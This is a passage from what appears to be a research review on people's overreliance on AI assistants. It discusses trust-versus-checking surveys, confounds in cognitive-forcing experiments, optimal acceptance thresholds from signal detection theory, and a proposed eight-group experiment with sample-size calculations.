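Signs like these might let an assistant add friction only when someone seems to be relying on it too much. But they are correlations from three tasks, and the same behaviour can be sensible elsewhere. Someone who knows a subject well may copy a whole paragraph because they can see that it's right. Participants were also told to use the chatbot and had too little time to finish comfortably without it, which may have encouraged copying.

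### Do people who trust more check less?

*Verification Without Distrust* (Pyae, 2026) surveyed 153 frequent chatbot users and found no detectable link between trusting a chatbot's answers and checking them. Of the respondents, 67% agreed that they double-check information before acting on it. The correlation between agreeing with this and agreeing that they generally trust the chatbot's answers was 0.01 (95% confidence interval −0.15 to 0.17).

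The survey used only one item for each measure, so noise could hide a relationship. If both items had a reliability of 0.50, which is only a guess, the interval for the true correlation would run from about −0.30 to 0.34. The result is also sensitive to a few respondents. When Pyae removed five people who had given the same rating to every item, the correlation changed to −0.12, still not significantly different from zero. Most respondents were students, many in computing or engineering. Respondents may also check less than they say.

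Someone who trusts an assistant may check less, but someone who checks often and finds few errors has grounds to trust it more. The two effects could cancel out in a survey. People may also check out of habit, or because the decision matters, whatever they think of the assistant. A fall in checking is therefore poor evidence of a rise in trust, and studies need to measure both.

### A first judgment changes the task

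Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 had participants record an answer before they saw the AI's. This lets researchers measure switching, but deciding first is itself a form of cognitive forcing. Most of what researchers know about switching therefore comes from people who had already thought about the problem, unlike someone who asks a chatbot which flat to rent before thinking it through.

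Advice on earlier cases may also influence participants' first judgments of later ones. Participants in the study by von Felten and colleagues diagnosed a series of patients, so the researchers included case order in their analysis.

Asking about confidence can also change behaviour. When people had no AI and no money at stake, they declined to answer 17% of the film questions in Study 2, which collected confidence ratings, and 32% in Study 3, which didn't. Marcoccia and colleagues suspected that the ratings encouraged guessing. The studies recruited different people, so the ratings may not explain the whole difference.

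A separate group without AI can replace the first judgment. Researchers can then calculate

excess agreement = share giving the AI's wrong answer with advice − share giving it without.

If 40% of people give the wrong answer after seeing it from the AI and 25% make the same mistake unaided, the excess is 15 percentage points. This comparison leaves the task unchanged but can't show which individuals switched answers.

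### Delays and questions that do several things at once

Besides postponing the answer, a delay gives the user time to think and may suggest that the AI is working hard. The wait in the meal experiment did all three, while the wait in Tan and colleagues' latency experiment gave people little to think about, so different results from the two experiments don't show that one length of delay is better than another.

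Clarifying questions have a similar problem, because they also improve the answer. Zheng and colleagues deliberately studied the questions and the improved answers together, since users get both in practice.

### Error rates and the best threshold

Researchers plant many errors because they need enough wrong answers to study, but this changes how careful people ought to be. In signal detection theory, the best acceptance threshold is

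c* = ln[k(1 − p)/p] / d′,

where ln is the natural logarithm, p is the probability that an answer is right, and k is how many times worse it is to accept a wrong answer than to reject a right one. It applies the same reasoning as the break-even rule for cognitive forcing.

In the smart-lock experiment, a third of answers were correct. With k = 1 and a d′ of 0.66, the best threshold was ln(2)/0.66, or about 1.1. Participants who answered questions had a threshold of −0.38, which was far too lenient and counts as overreliance. If the assistant were right 90% of the time, the best threshold would be −3.3, and a threshold of −0.38 would be far too cautious.

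Participants had little way of knowing the right threshold. Many probably based their expectations on assistants that make fewer mistakes, and a single session gave them little chance to adjust. The smart-lock study, for example, took a median of 17 minutes. Sessions this short can't show whether people get used to a pause and start to ignore it, or learn that they should pay attention when an assistant expresses doubt.

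Most experiments also use few tasks. All five film studies asked the same six questions, and the trial with doctors used six cases. Peh and colleagues note that how well a person does depends heavily on which tasks they get, so measuring ability reliably requires many tasks. Adding a thousand people to the film studies would make the result more precise for those six questions, but wouldn't show that it holds for leases or medicines.

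### An experiment to separate the effects

A single experiment could vary time, a first judgment and added information independently. Participants would choose between flats with the help of an assistant, and each of the three factors would have two levels, making eight groups:

- **Time.** The assistant's answer appears after 10 or 40 seconds. The flats stay on screen, and a message explains that the wait is fixed in advance and has nothing to do with how hard the AI is working.
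- **First judgment.** Participants either record a choice during the wait or simply look at the flats. Both groups wait equally long, so a difference between them can't come from extra time.
- **Added information.** Everyone fills in a form about their preferences beforehand. The assistant uses it for half of the participants and ignores it for the rest, so the effort of giving information is the same.

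Each participant would do 12 tasks drawn from a larger set. In three of these tasks, the recommended flat would break a stated requirement, for example by becoming available two weeks too late. These faults would be equally common in all eight groups, which isolates the effect on users. A separate test without participants could measure how many mistakes the extra information prevents.

The main outcome would be the share of faulty recommendations that participants accept, which can be measured without asking for their own judgment first. The experiment should also measure how often they accept correct recommendations, to distinguish how well they spot faulty ones from how readily they accept recommendations in general. It should also ask participants how many of the next 100 answers they expect to be right.

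It could measure premature commitment too, which few of the studies above attempted. If the availability date appears only when the user opens the full listing, then

premature commitment rate = recommendations accepted before opening the listing / all recommendations accepted.

This counts hasty acceptance of correct recommendations as well as faulty ones.

To estimate the sample, suppose that one level of a factor leads people to accept 55% of faulty recommendations and the other 45%. The number of faulty recommendations needed at each level is

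n = (zα + zβ)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

An 80% chance of detecting the difference requires zβ = 0.84. Testing three factors, with a correction that keeps the overall false-alarm rate at 5%, requires zα = 2.39. This gives

n = 10.5 × 0.495 / 0.01 ≈ 520.

Each person judges three faulty recommendations, but their decisions will resemble one another. With a correlation of 0.3 between them, the number of people at each level is

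520 × [1 + (3 − 1) × 0.3] / 3 ≈ 277.

That makes about 554 people, or 70 in each of the eight groups. All three comparisons use the same participants, because half of them are at each level of every factor. The correlation of 0.3 is a guess that a pilot study should check. If it were 0.5, the total would be nearly 700.

The experiment would need about four times as many participants, or roughly 2,200, to detect a 10-point interaction between factors, for example if a longer wait helped 10 points more without a first judgment than with one. In the film studies, Marcoccia and colleagues calculated that 648 people would be enough to detect a "small" interaction between AI access and money. Given how much people varied in Study 2, "small" meant about 14 percentage points. The study found an interaction of −3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −10 to +3, so a moderate interaction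 remains possible.

Another group could be asked clarifying questions in the conversation instead of receiving the form. Comparing this group with an otherwise identical one whose form the assistant used would show whether being asked in conversation has its own effect. Detecting a 10-point difference between the two would take about 210 people in each group.

Three faults in 12 tasks is still a high error rate. A follow-up could keep the same three faults but spread 60 tasks over several weeks. This would lower the error rate to 5% and show whether any benefit lasts once the pause or the first judgment has become routine.
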